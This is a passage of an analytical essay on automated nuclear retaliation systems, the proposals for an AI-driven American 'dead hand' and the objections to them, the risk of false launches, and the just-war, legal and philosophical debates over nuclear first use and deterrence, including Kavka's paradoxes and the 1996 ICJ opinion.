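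The enemy may also benefit. Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack implies that an enemy who knows the leader can safely wait has less reason to strike first.

This argument is limited because the machine protects the launch order but not the weapons. The machine is most useful to a state whose submarines would survive an attack but whose command links might not. A state that keeps most of its missiles in silos would still lose many of them by waiting, leaving few for the machine to launch.

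The machine also needs a way to detect that the leaders are dead, and the obvious sign is that they have stopped communicating. But if the machine treats silence as evidence of a successful enemy attack, a communications failure could become a reason to launch. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions as well makes this much less likely. Slantchev describes the opposite response to silence, which the United States adopted for its bombers. In a crisis, the bombers flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a broken radio led to a cancelled mission.

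### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system based on artificial intelligence. Their main concern was that new weapons would give less warning than ballistic missiles, which allow half an hour at most. They quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might also escape detection for much of their flight. Lowther and McGiffin argued that a president with six minutes at most might not be able to make a considered decision and get an order out.

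They discussed three other ways to deal with the problem:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept many deaths in the first strike and the possible loss of its leaders.
- It could strike pre-emptively when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. The two authors called this antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
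- It could station missiles close to its adversaries so that they had as little warning as Americans did, in the hope of pushing everyone towards arms control. They credited this approach with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but warned that a race for first-strike dominance would follow if one nuclear power refused to take part.

A policy of pre-emption would give an adversary more reason to expect an American first strike, as would missiles near the border. Forces that can survive an attack would reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first.

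In the automated option, the president would approve responses in advance. Software would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fit and direct the forces to carry it out. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) summed this up as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were more hesitant than this summary suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a program could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one had learned the board game Go. They also said their main concern was not to persuade the United States to choose this option over the others.

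*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, makes a more definite proposal. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match them to the closest option and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each reading of the data, and any disagreement would go to a person.

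Working through the options calmly beforehand, as this plan proposes, would help whoever had to decide, even without automated launch. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president facing a real attack would be making these decisions for the first time.

Requiring several algorithms to agree is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. If three programs each misread the data one time in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a billion. But if the same faulty sensor data can mislead all of them, they may be wrong together nearly as often as one would be alone.

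A bigger problem is that the automatic mode would not give leaders more time. The article credits Perimeter, the Soviet system, with giving leaders a chance to ride out a first strike, and suggests that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. But the proposed system would launch when it detected incoming weapons. This is launch on warning without a president's decision, and a false alarm could start a war that a patient leader would have avoided. To provide the benefit the article describes, the system would have to launch only after it detected explosions.

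O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters, which is inland at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but that was also true during the Cold War. O'Brien argues convincingly that these weapons did not suddenly shrink the president's decision time, although the older danger to Washington remains. To address that danger, he suggests cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying a "letter of last resort" with instructions for the crew.

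O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have the information it needed. An adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and networks once the war began. A program playing Go, by contrast, always has complete information about the board. O'Brien asked how a launch system designed to tolerate missing and misleading data would do any better than the people it replaced.

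O'Brien does want software to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Meanwhile, military leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. A program that connected the photographs in time could have warned them without being involved in launch decisions.

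Other supporters of military AI set a similar limit. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants models that estimate how China would react to different American strikes, but opposes letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire insists that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to delegate decisions once nuclear war has begun, possibly some of them to AI. The introduction to that interview suggests that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. One possible reason is that Russia, according to O'Brien, fears that precise conventional weapons and missile defences could give the United States a first-strike advantage.

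### How often could the machine be wrong?

Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is *a* without the machine and *b* with it, and the machine has a yearly chance *f* of launching by mistake. If these chances are small, the yearly chance of nuclear war is *a* without the machine and about *b* + *f* with it. The machine lowers the chance of war only if *f* is less than *a* − *b*, the amount by which it reduces the chance of attack.

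If a is 0.2% and b is 0.1%, then f must be below 0.1%, which means the machine must launch by mistake less than once in 1,000 years on average. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The rule also assumes that a war started by a false launch would do as much harm as one started by an enemy attack.

The better deterrence already works, the less often an automated launch system can launch by mistake and still reduce the overall risk of nuclear war. If the chance of attack were 0.02% a year without the system, even a system that prevented every attack would have to launch by mistake less than once in 5,000 years.

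People can also launch by mistake, so a machine that gave leaders more time to decide should be allowed a somewhat higher risk of false launch. Suppose it let leaders give up launch on warning, and this cut the yearly chance of a mistaken human launch from 0.05% to 0.01%. In the first example, the acceptable yearly chance of a false launch by the machine would rise from 0.1% to 0.14%, or about one false launch in 700 years.

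Kahn's objection weakens the case for the machine. If a war with the machine were twice as destructive as a war without it, the machine would reduce expected destruction only if 2 × (b + f) were less than a. With a at 0.2% and b at 0.1%, even a machine that never made a mistake (f = 0) would leave expected destruction unchanged.

No one could run a machine for long enough to show that it met the standard. To be 95% confident that it launches by mistake less than once in 1,000 years, engineers would need to watch it run for about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch. They could simulate those years much faster, but the simulation would include only situations they had thought of. A machine that launched by mistake once in 1,000 years on average would still have a nearly 5% chance of doing so within 50 years.

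Kahn asked people about a similar choice, and according to Wohlstetter, most preferred a system that was vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war. By the rule above, they were right unless the vulnerability added more than one percentage point to the risk of attack over the same period.

### Automated threats of first use

A government could also program a machine to use nuclear weapons first if an opponent crossed some line short of a nuclear attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out a theory of how this might help an aggressor. Governments can also commit themselves by threatening in public, so that backing down embarrasses them at home, by putting forces on high alert, or by letting junior commanders decide. But in each case somebody must still choose to launch, and the target may doubt that anyone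 would invite national destruction. A program would launch once the line was crossed, unless its designers had built in some restraint. On this theory, the target should therefore think a launch more likely and be more willing to give way.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) use the example of Russia invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO sends help. They argue that people would normally doubt such a threat because NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons and because there is a norm against using them. Automation might overcome some of that doubt, and their surveys in Britain gave this idea some support, though not consistently. Their theory also predicts a disadvantage for the aggressor, since automating the threat should make people in the threatened country more willing to spend on their armed forces and less willing to give up nuclear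 weapons. They stress that none of this means states should build automated launch systems.

An automated first-use threat would be harder to design than automated retaliation. Sensors can measure the radiation, shock waves and changes in air pressure that nuclear explosions produce. "NATO intervention" is a much vaguer trigger, since a shipment of ammunition might count, or a single drone, or a squadron of fighters that crosses the border by accident. The machine would need something like the well-informed computer in Kahn's second design, and it would have many more ways to make a mistake.

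A machine that always launches when NATO intervenes would also create more risk than the aggressor needs. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a risk of just over 5% was enough to make the target give way. With this machine, an aggressor that has misjudged NATO's resolve gets a nuclear war rather than a small chance of one. Schelling's roulette wheel would avoid that certainty by launching only some of the time, but the target would have to believe the odds.

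When it works as designed, an automated system for nuclear first use starts a nuclear war, while one for retaliation launches only after someone else has started one.

### Problems with the commitment

People would still design the system and turn it on, and, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge, they might be able to override it. If a leader can switch the system off, an opponent may expect the leader to do so, which makes the threat little more believable than an ordinary one. Without an off switch, nobody can stop a mistaken launch. An off switch weakens the threat less when the system is meant to retaliate after the leaders are dead, because nobody is left to use the switch. But in the Estonian example, the Russian leaders would be alive when NATO troops arrived and would have strong reasons to turn the system off.

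A retaliation machine also cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret. Slantchev points to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device without telling the Americans. A secret machine could still reassure the leaders who own it, which would give them a reason to wait during an alarm.

Telling the enemy about an automated launch system does not prove that it exists. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, from June 1959, records Nikita Khrushchev's warning to the American politician Averell Harriman that "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically". Lowther and McGiffin date the Soviet Perimeter system to the late 1980s, so Khrushchev was probably bluffing or speaking loosely. A government could prove its claim by letting the other side inspect the system, but the inspectors might learn how to disable it. Slantchev warns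 that if a state really has tied its hands but its opponent doesn't believe it, the commitment can cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

An opponent who does believe the machine will respond can try to advance in steps too small to trigger it, which Slantchev calls "salami tactics". In Slantchev's example, the Soviet Union takes over West Berlin gradually. It sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local army, and then cuts the road to the city. No single step is clearly an invasion. A machine with a sensitive trigger might start a war over the advisers, and one with a less sensitive trigger might let the city fall. Kahn's doomsday machine, set to react to five nuclear explosions, would not have reacted to four.

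Commitment also stops working when both sides can commit. In Slantchev's game, each state loses 5 if both remove the option of backing down. The choice of whether to commit is then itself a game of chicken, and each state has a reason to commit first. Two machines that only retaliate could coexist for years, although a mistaken launch by either would set off the other. But two first-use machines might have incompatible triggers. If each government had programmed its machine to punish the other for building one, as in Kahn's rival criminal codes, the conditions for both to launch would be met as soon as they were switched on.

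## The ethics of using nuclear weapons first and of threatening to

A regime that fires a nuclear weapon to save itself may be acting rationally and still be committing a grave wrong. Deterrence theory considers only the losses that a government cares about. A moral argument must also consider the people on the other side, and some acts may be wrong regardless of what they would achieve.

Most writing on the subject starts from just-war theory, an old and largely Christian body of thought about when states may fight and how. Three of its tests matter here. Discrimination forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm, including unintended civilian deaths, outweighs the good they do. Last resort forbids using a nuclear weapon if something less terrible would work.

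### Three possible targets

Destroying a city to kill or frighten its people fails the test of discrimination, which many just-war writers consider enough to condemn it. Defenders of the Hiroshima bombing argue that it ended the war and saved more lives than it took. That argument concerns proportionality, and even if the numbers are right, it does not answer the objection that the bombing used the killing of civilians as a means to end the war. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), adds that the alternative, an invasion of Japan, looked necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender. He thought the Americans should have tried negotiating, so on his account the bombing also fails the test of last resort.

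Destroying a headquarters in the middle of a city would very rarely justify killing a few hundred thousand people, even if the headquarters were the real target. Just-war writers distinguish deaths that an attacker intends from deaths that the attacker only foresees, but the principle of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the foreseen deaths against the military gain.

The case for first use is much stronger against forces at sea or in a desert. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice (1996), the United Nations' main court, that a low-yield weapon used against warships or against troops in a sparsely populated area might kill comparatively few civilians. Schwebel (1996), the court's American vice-president, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* that he could not accept that killing many millions of people in their cities might be lawful. But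 he thought a nuclear depth charge might well be lawful against a submarine about to fire nuclear missiles, because it would kill no civilians immediately, the missiles would do vastly more harm, and a conventional depth charge might fail to sink the submarine. He was less sure about a nuclear attack on an army in a desert, which might be lawful in some circumstances but not in others.

The verdict changes if the attack might lead to a larger war. If a strike on warships kills no civilians itself but carries a 1% chance of an all-out war that would kill 100 million civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths is one million. To bring that number below 1,000, the chance of all-out war would have to be under one in 100,000. By this calculation, an attack on Schwebel's submarine is easier to justify than an attack on most targets, because a nuclear attack is coming anyway.

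The last-resort condition is also easier for the weaker side to meet. A state with good conventional weapons can usually sink a ship or stop an army without using nuclear weapons, while a state that is losing may have no other option left.

The tests conflict most over a pre-emptive strike on missile silos. Silos are military targets, so the strike can pass the test of discrimination. But the attacker would have to explode warheads at or near ground level to destroy hardened silos, and would have to do so at a great many of them. Each explosion throws up radioactive dust that can kill people hundreds of kilometres downwind.

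In the earlier example of pre-emption, striking first meant a loss of 60 and being attacked meant a loss of 100, so striking first had the lower expected loss only if the probability of attack was above 60%. Counting the deaths of foreign civilians in the strike as a further loss of 30 raises that threshold to 90% if the government would not have killed civilians in reply to an attack. If it would have killed just as many in reply, the threshold is about 69%, because waiting also risks those deaths.

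Even then, proportionality and last resort can give different answers. A government that is 95% sure it is about to be attacked may be able to justify striking first on expected deaths. But it could still wait, and there is a 5% chance that it would be killing people to stop an attack that was never coming. If last resort requires certainty, it rules out pre-emption altogether, because a government can be certain only once the missiles are in the air.

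### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows one exception to the ban on attacking civilians, which he calls a supreme emergency. A community may have to do what is normally forbidden when it faces a danger that is both imminent and extraordinary in kind, such as enslavement or massacre. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks the bombing was defensible while Britain stood nearly alone against the Nazis and had no other way to hit back, but not later, when it had other ways to win.

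This exception could excuse nuclear first use by a state facing a genocidal invader, provided that first use would stop the invader. It probably would not stop a nuclear-armed invader, which might annihilate the defender instead of conquering it. The exception applies even less well to retaliation after a country has been destroyed, because nothing remains to save. It is also easy to abuse, since leaders of a losing state have a strong incentive to describe their own fall as the end of their people.

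Walzer also applies the idea of supreme emergency to deterrence. He holds that states threaten an evil act to avoid having to commit it, and that the nuclear age has made supreme emergency permanent. He tolerates the threat for now but insists that governments look for a way to stop relying on it. This stretches the original idea a good deal, because a danger that lasts for decades is not imminent in the way a German invasion was in 1940.

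### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The case against nuclear threats starts from the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) explains that the principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes.

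Three Catholic thinkers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, apply this to governments in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argue that it is always wrong to intend the death of innocent people, and that maintaining the Western deterrent was wrong because it included an intention to kill Soviet civilians if the Soviet Union attacked. They conclude that the West should give it up unilaterally, even at the risk of Soviet domination. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin credits the philosopher Anthony Kenny with a similar argument, based on the wrongness of using the weapons.

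Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, divides people who reject full-scale nuclear war but still defend the deterrent into two groups. The first group thinks that certain uses of the weapons would be legitimate, so a state can keep them for those uses, but an enemy may fear mainly the other uses. The second group accepts that using the weapons would be wrong but defends having them anyway, and so seems to be recommending a bluff. Finnis and his co-authors reply that a large organisation cannot bluff the way one person can. A president may privately have decided never to launch, but the crews have trained to turn their keys when a valid order arrives, and the system depends on their being willing to.

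A nuclear bluff may have worked against Iraq in 1991. That January, just before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, not to use chemical or biological weapons. By Baker's account, which Schwebel quotes, the president had decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, and Baker deliberately left the opposite impression. Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads but did not use them. Aziz later told the UN inspector Rolf Ekeus that the fear of nuclear retaliation had been decisive, though Ekeus warned that this might be a convenient excuse for losing the war.

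Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Baker was hinting at nuclear first use. Schwebel considered the threat lawful and "intensely desirable". The threat does not violate the Wrongful Intentions Principle either, since the president did not intend to carry it out, although misleading Aziz might still need to be justified. But this bluff is hard to repeat, because Baker described it in his 1995 memoirs.

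#### The Catholic bishops and the popes

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) is the best-known attempt to work these principles into policy. The American bishops adopted this pastoral letter by 238 votes to 9 (United States Catholic Conference, 1983). In the official summary, which is not part of the letter, they say they see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war "on however restricted a scale" and that states must resist non-nuclear attacks by non-nuclear means. The bishops urged NATO to move quickly towards no first use but accepted that the change would take time and require an adequate alternative defence.

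The bishops gave deterrence only "strictly conditional" acceptance, following Pope John Paul II, who had said in 1982 that deterrence might still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament. They also ruled out intending any indiscriminate or disproportionate use of nuclear weapons, even to save one's own life. These positions are difficult to combine because they leave only a deterrent that threatens carefully limited retaliation, and the bishops were "highly skeptical" that a nuclear war could stay limited.

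The bishops' letter presents the ban on intentionally killing civilians as a binding principle, but no first use as a prudential judgement about circumstances, on which people of good will may differ. The West Germans who wrote to the bishops in defence of first use disagreed with them largely about those circumstances.

Later popes withdrew the concession. America, a Catholic magazine, points out that nuclear-armed states made deterrence permanent when they should have been disarming, and that Benedict XVI called this "baneful" in 2006. Pope Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession in 2017, and at Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. One can read this as the old conditional judgement applied to new facts, because the disarmament that was supposed to excuse deterrence had not happened. But condemning possession goes further than condemning an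 intention to use the weapons, since it also covers a state that has privately decided never to launch.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka thought the Wrongful Intentions Principle might fail for deterrence. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It expects that a bluff would be discovered, so it must intend to retaliate. It also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because this would kill millions of innocent people after deterrence had failed.

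He called this a Special Deterrent Situation and gave it four conditions:

1. The defender probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
2. The intention would very probably prevent that act.
3. The threatened harm is very large and roughly equal to the harm of that act, or smaller.
4. The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

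Kavka then added the moral assumption that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences. He limited this to cases in which people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and in which the best option carries at most a small risk of doing something that is always wrong. The last limit accommodates absolutists, who forbid the deliberate killing of innocents but need not forbid every small risk of it.

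The first paradox is that retaliating would be wrong but forming the intention to retaliate is right, because the intention will probably prevent the attack and will probably never lead to any killing. Kavka explains that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has a separate effect on the enemy, and if it succeeds, nobody performs the intended act. A leader can strongly want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out at all.

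The second paradox is that a good and rational leader cannot form this intention. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and acts on such reasons, can't simply decide to retaliate. A vengeful leader, though a worse person, could easily form the intention and so do the right thing.

Kavka's third paradox is that it might be morally right for the good leader to make himself a worse person on purpose, for example through re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka noted that a defender might instead hand the decision to a vengeful subordinate or a programmed machine.

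One objection is that such a programme would probably fail, so the leader should just bluff. Kavka answered that the leader could do both, and that with this much at stake even a small improvement in the odds is worth having. A second objection, which he took from Thomas Nagel, is that the idea of a justified sacrifice of one's integrity makes no sense, because doing what is justified preserves integrity. Kavka replied that a person can rightly start a process that later makes him less virtuous. He also argued that a partly corrupt government that already intends to retaliate might do wrong by reforming itself.

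Absolutists can still reject Kavka's argument by forbidding the intention itself, or any deliberate risk of killing the innocent. Kavka thought this gave too little weight to the victims of the attack. His opponents can reply that he has assumed the point in dispute, which is whether consequences take priority when the stakes are high enough.

Kavka's argument about threats to retaliate against nuclear attack is weaker when applied to threats of first use. In a made-up example, a threat halves the chance of a nuclear attack, from 10% to 5%, and the defender would carry it out half the time if attacked. The attack does 100 units of harm and the retaliation another 100, so the expected harm is 10 without the threat and 7.5 with it. If the threat is instead to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear war, and the invasion does only 20 units of harm, the same chances raise the expected harm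 from 2 to 3.5. This threat fails the third of Kavka's conditions, because the threatened harm is five times as large as the harm it would prevent. Its supporters have to argue that it deters much better than this, or that conquest is nearly as bad as nuclear war.

### Could it be rational to carry out the threat?

David Gauthier, a philosopher who worked on rational choice, argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if adopting a deterrent intention has the best expected result, taking into account the chance of having to act on it, then carrying it out is rational too.

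For instance, an intention to retaliate might cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. If an attack does a country 100 units of harm and retaliating adds another 50, the expected harm is 10 without the intention and 1.5 with it. A leader who plans to drop the intention after an attack does not really have it and gets no benefit from it. Gauthier therefore assesses the policy as a whole and would not let the leader reassess the retaliation separately.

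The obvious objection is that after an attack the leader faces a choice between losing 100 and losing 150, and the policy has already failed to prevent the attack, which was its benefit. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, admired Gauthier's paper but sided with Kavka, who held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, though the act remains irrational when the time comes. Lewis added that if the stakes are so high that acting irrationally would also be immoral, the paradoxes about rationality and morality become the same one.

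Gauthier's supporters can point out that people keep promises after they have received the benefit, and few would call them irrational for it. But keeping a promise usually benefits the person who relied on it. Retaliation after deterrence has failed benefits nobody, and most of the people it kills never took part in the bargain. An attack may also show that the policy rested on a mistake, perhaps because the enemy never believed the threat or launched by accident. It would be strange to keep following a plan after learning that one of its premises was false.

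Gauthier's argument is also about what is rational given the agent's aims. Even if the argument is sound, a leader who gives no weight to foreign civilians' lives could rationally kill millions of them, and the moral objection would remain.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

International law contains a version of the Wrongful Intentions Principle. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice considered whether the threat or use of these weapons is ever permitted. The court held that if a use of force would be illegal, so would a threat to use it. According to the United Nations' summary of the opinion, no government argued otherwise, not even those that relied on deterrence. The court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

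In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must satisfy both the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and bans causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive legal ban on the weapons. A treaty that took effect in 2021 bans them for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

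The most disputed paragraph passed on the president's casting vote after the judges split seven to seven. In it, the court found that nuclear use would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether this was still true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

The judges disagreed less about the general rule than the tie suggests. IPPNW, a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, counts the vote as in effect ten to four for general illegality, because three of the seven dissenters wanted a complete ban without exceptions. Even Schwebel, one of the remaining four, called the first sentence "not unreasonable".

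The judges disagreed about whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons to ensure its survival. Gilbert Guillaume of France reasoned that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, so the opinion implicitly permitted nuclear use as a last means of survival. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, disagreed with that reading and thought it rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's. Carl-August Fleischhauer would have allowed the use of nuclear weapons as a last resort, within extremely narrow limits. Abdul Koroma complained that the opinion let the states most likely to use the weapons judge for themselves whether doing so was lawful. Schwebel objected that the court had found no law on the most important question.

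The gap that the judges left matters mainly for first use. They did not limit it to replies to nuclear attack, so a state about to be conquered by conventional forces could invoke it, though a state trying to frighten an opponent out of a disputed province could not. It is less clear whether a state could invoke it to defend an ally. The court's reasoning refers to a state acting when "its" own survival is at stake, while the final ruling refers to the survival of "a State", which might include an ally. The judges also did not say whether a state survives if only its government falls.

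### Where the answer depends on facts

Facts about nuclear war cannot settle whether it is ever right to kill innocent people deliberately to save a larger number. Finnis and a strict consequentialist could agree on every probability and still disagree about that. Moral argument can at least show what each position implies. For instance, someone who accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle cannot defend a sincere threat against cities merely by saying that nobody expects to carry it out.

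But most judgements about particular uses and policies also require a forecast of their effects. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, proposed five maxims in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986): self-defence is a just but limited cause, and states should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, should minimise harm to innocent people, should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and should reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons over time. Supporters and opponents of no first use could both accept all five and still disagree about whether threatening first use raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war.

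Because nobody can measure these risks, moral and legal judgments depend a good deal on who bears the burden of proof. The bishops place it on anyone who claims that a nuclear war can stay limited. The International Court of Justice declined to endorse the view of the states defending small-scale nuclear use because they had not specified when such use would be justified or whether it would tend to escalate. The British Attorney-General, whom Schwebel quotes, objected to critics who assume in advance that no threat could ever justify using a nuclear weapon. On the same evidence, a strike on warships far from land might be acceptable or forbidden, depending on which of these starting points one chooses.

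## The moral argument for keeping the decision human

The usual objection to automated launch is that a person should make the decision. There are at least four different reasons for thinking so, and someone could accept one and reject the rest:

- A person can use knowledge that the system's designers left out.
- Others can hold a person responsible.
- A person can refuse to kill millions once retaliation can no longer deter anyone.
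- Taking time to deliberate has value in itself.

These arguments all concern what people can or ought to do, but much of the case for automation rests on doubts about whether a frightened leader would do it.

### Knowledge that the designers left out

At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), hosted by the Washington think tank CSIS, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that AI copes badly with situations unlike those in its training data, and that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. People can also draw on context, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he doubted a warning that showed only five missiles.

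Designers could now add a rule about small attacks, but they cannot write rules for events that nobody has imagined. Suppose a nuclear bomb destroys a port, and within minutes the government that owned the bomb phones to say that a rogue submarine crew fired it and to give the submarine's location. A leader could take that call into account, but a machine connected only to radiation and shock sensors could not.

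Nuclear war would be new to people too, and a person only helps by knowing something the machine does not. A president on a conference call mostly hears a summary of what the sensors and warning teams have reported. A duty officer who knows the equipment is more likely to notice something odd. So this argument supports keeping people in the warning centres at least as strongly as it supports leaving the decision to the president.

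The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning, a claim that Robillard disputes in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. Even if Purves and his colleagues are right, a government could write a narrow rule, such as launching only after ten cities have been destroyed. But that rule would not account for circumstances that might make retaliation wrong.

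### Responsibility

A learning machine may do something that its makers and users could not have predicted. Blaming them then seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this gap would make autonomous weapons unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He considers this the least that an army owes its enemies and their grieving relatives.

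Sparrow imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned its buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns may make choices they never encouraged. The commanding officer accepted some risk, as a gunner does when a shell may land off target, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer if the machine really chose its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible.

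This argument applies to some launch systems better than others. A device that fires a fixed set of missiles after five nuclear explosions neither learns nor picks targets, and Sparrow accepts that simple weapons raise no new problem of this kind. The gap arises when a learning program interprets the warning data, even if a human gives the order to launch. Sparrow raises the same problem about a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft that an AI has wrongly labelled hostile.

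Sparrow also suggests that weapons of mass destruction already fail his test, because nobody who uses them decides which civilians will die. If so, his argument implies that it is wrong for a president, as well as a machine, to bomb a city with such weapons.

Several writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would assign responsibility through the military chain of command. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do harm. Robillard writes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there are no killer robots, "just us".

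These replies are more convincing for nuclear launch than for a robot on a battlefield. A head of government would presumably approve the system and have it switched on, knowing what it was for. If it stayed on for decades, each later leader would be responsible for leaving it on. Someone is to blame whether a human or a machine makes the decision, so responsibility is a weak reason to prefer a human. What they are to blame for does differ, because a president who orders a launch kills people, while one who activates a machine exposes them to a risk of being killed.

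### Does a machine escape Kavka's paradox?

Kavka's problem is that a good leader cannot sincerely intend a wrongful retaliation. Automation seems to solve it, because nobody has to intend to retaliate later. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an enemy without the paradox.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to build a device that will force one to do it. Dworkin thought this assumed what Lackey had to prove. Kavka replied in his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), that the machine has no intentions. The person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack and, at most, to risk starting a physical process that ends in killing. On this view, setting up the machine is wrong only if that risk is unjustified.

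The moral question is then about activating the machine, because that is when the leader puts innocent people at risk. Dworkin noted that the machine makes an attack less likely, because the threat is more believable, but makes retaliation more likely if an attack comes, because nobody can have second thoughts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 5% chance of being attacked if its leader would retaliate half the time, and a 3% chance if a machine would always retaliate. An attack and a retaliation each do 100 units of harm. The machine lowers expected harm to the defending country from 5 to 3 but raises expected harm to the attacking country from 2.5 to 3, so the total falls from 7.5 to 6. If the machine also has a 1% chance of launching by mistake, and the other country fires back, the total rises to 8. Mistaken launches by the leader would also raise the leader's total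 above 7.5.

Dworkin thinks that whether a retaliatory device is permissible depends on more than how many civilians it kills. He compares two imaginary devices that can each turn back half of all incoming missiles. The "bounce-back" device returns missiles to wherever they came from, which may be near a city. The "autoretaliator" sends them to cities its owner has chosen as targets. Both devices might kill the same number of civilians. But if the enemy moved its missiles away from its cities, the bounce-back device would still work as intended. The autoretaliator's owner needs civilians to remain in danger, because the threat to them deters the enemy. Dworkin considers only the bounce-back device permissible, and by his reasoning a retaliation machine aimed at cities is wrong too.

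Kavka answers that a person may throw a stick of dynamite out of the window to save himself, although it might hurt passers-by. This comparison misses Dworkin's point, because throwing the dynamite saves him whether or not anyone is outside, but a machine aimed at cities deters only because people live in them.

Kavka has a stronger reply to Dworkin's other demand, that a state must be able to show the people it threatens that they gain from the policy. He says this standard would bar societies from quarantining the sick or allowing cars, which endanger people who do not drive.

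### The freedom to refuse

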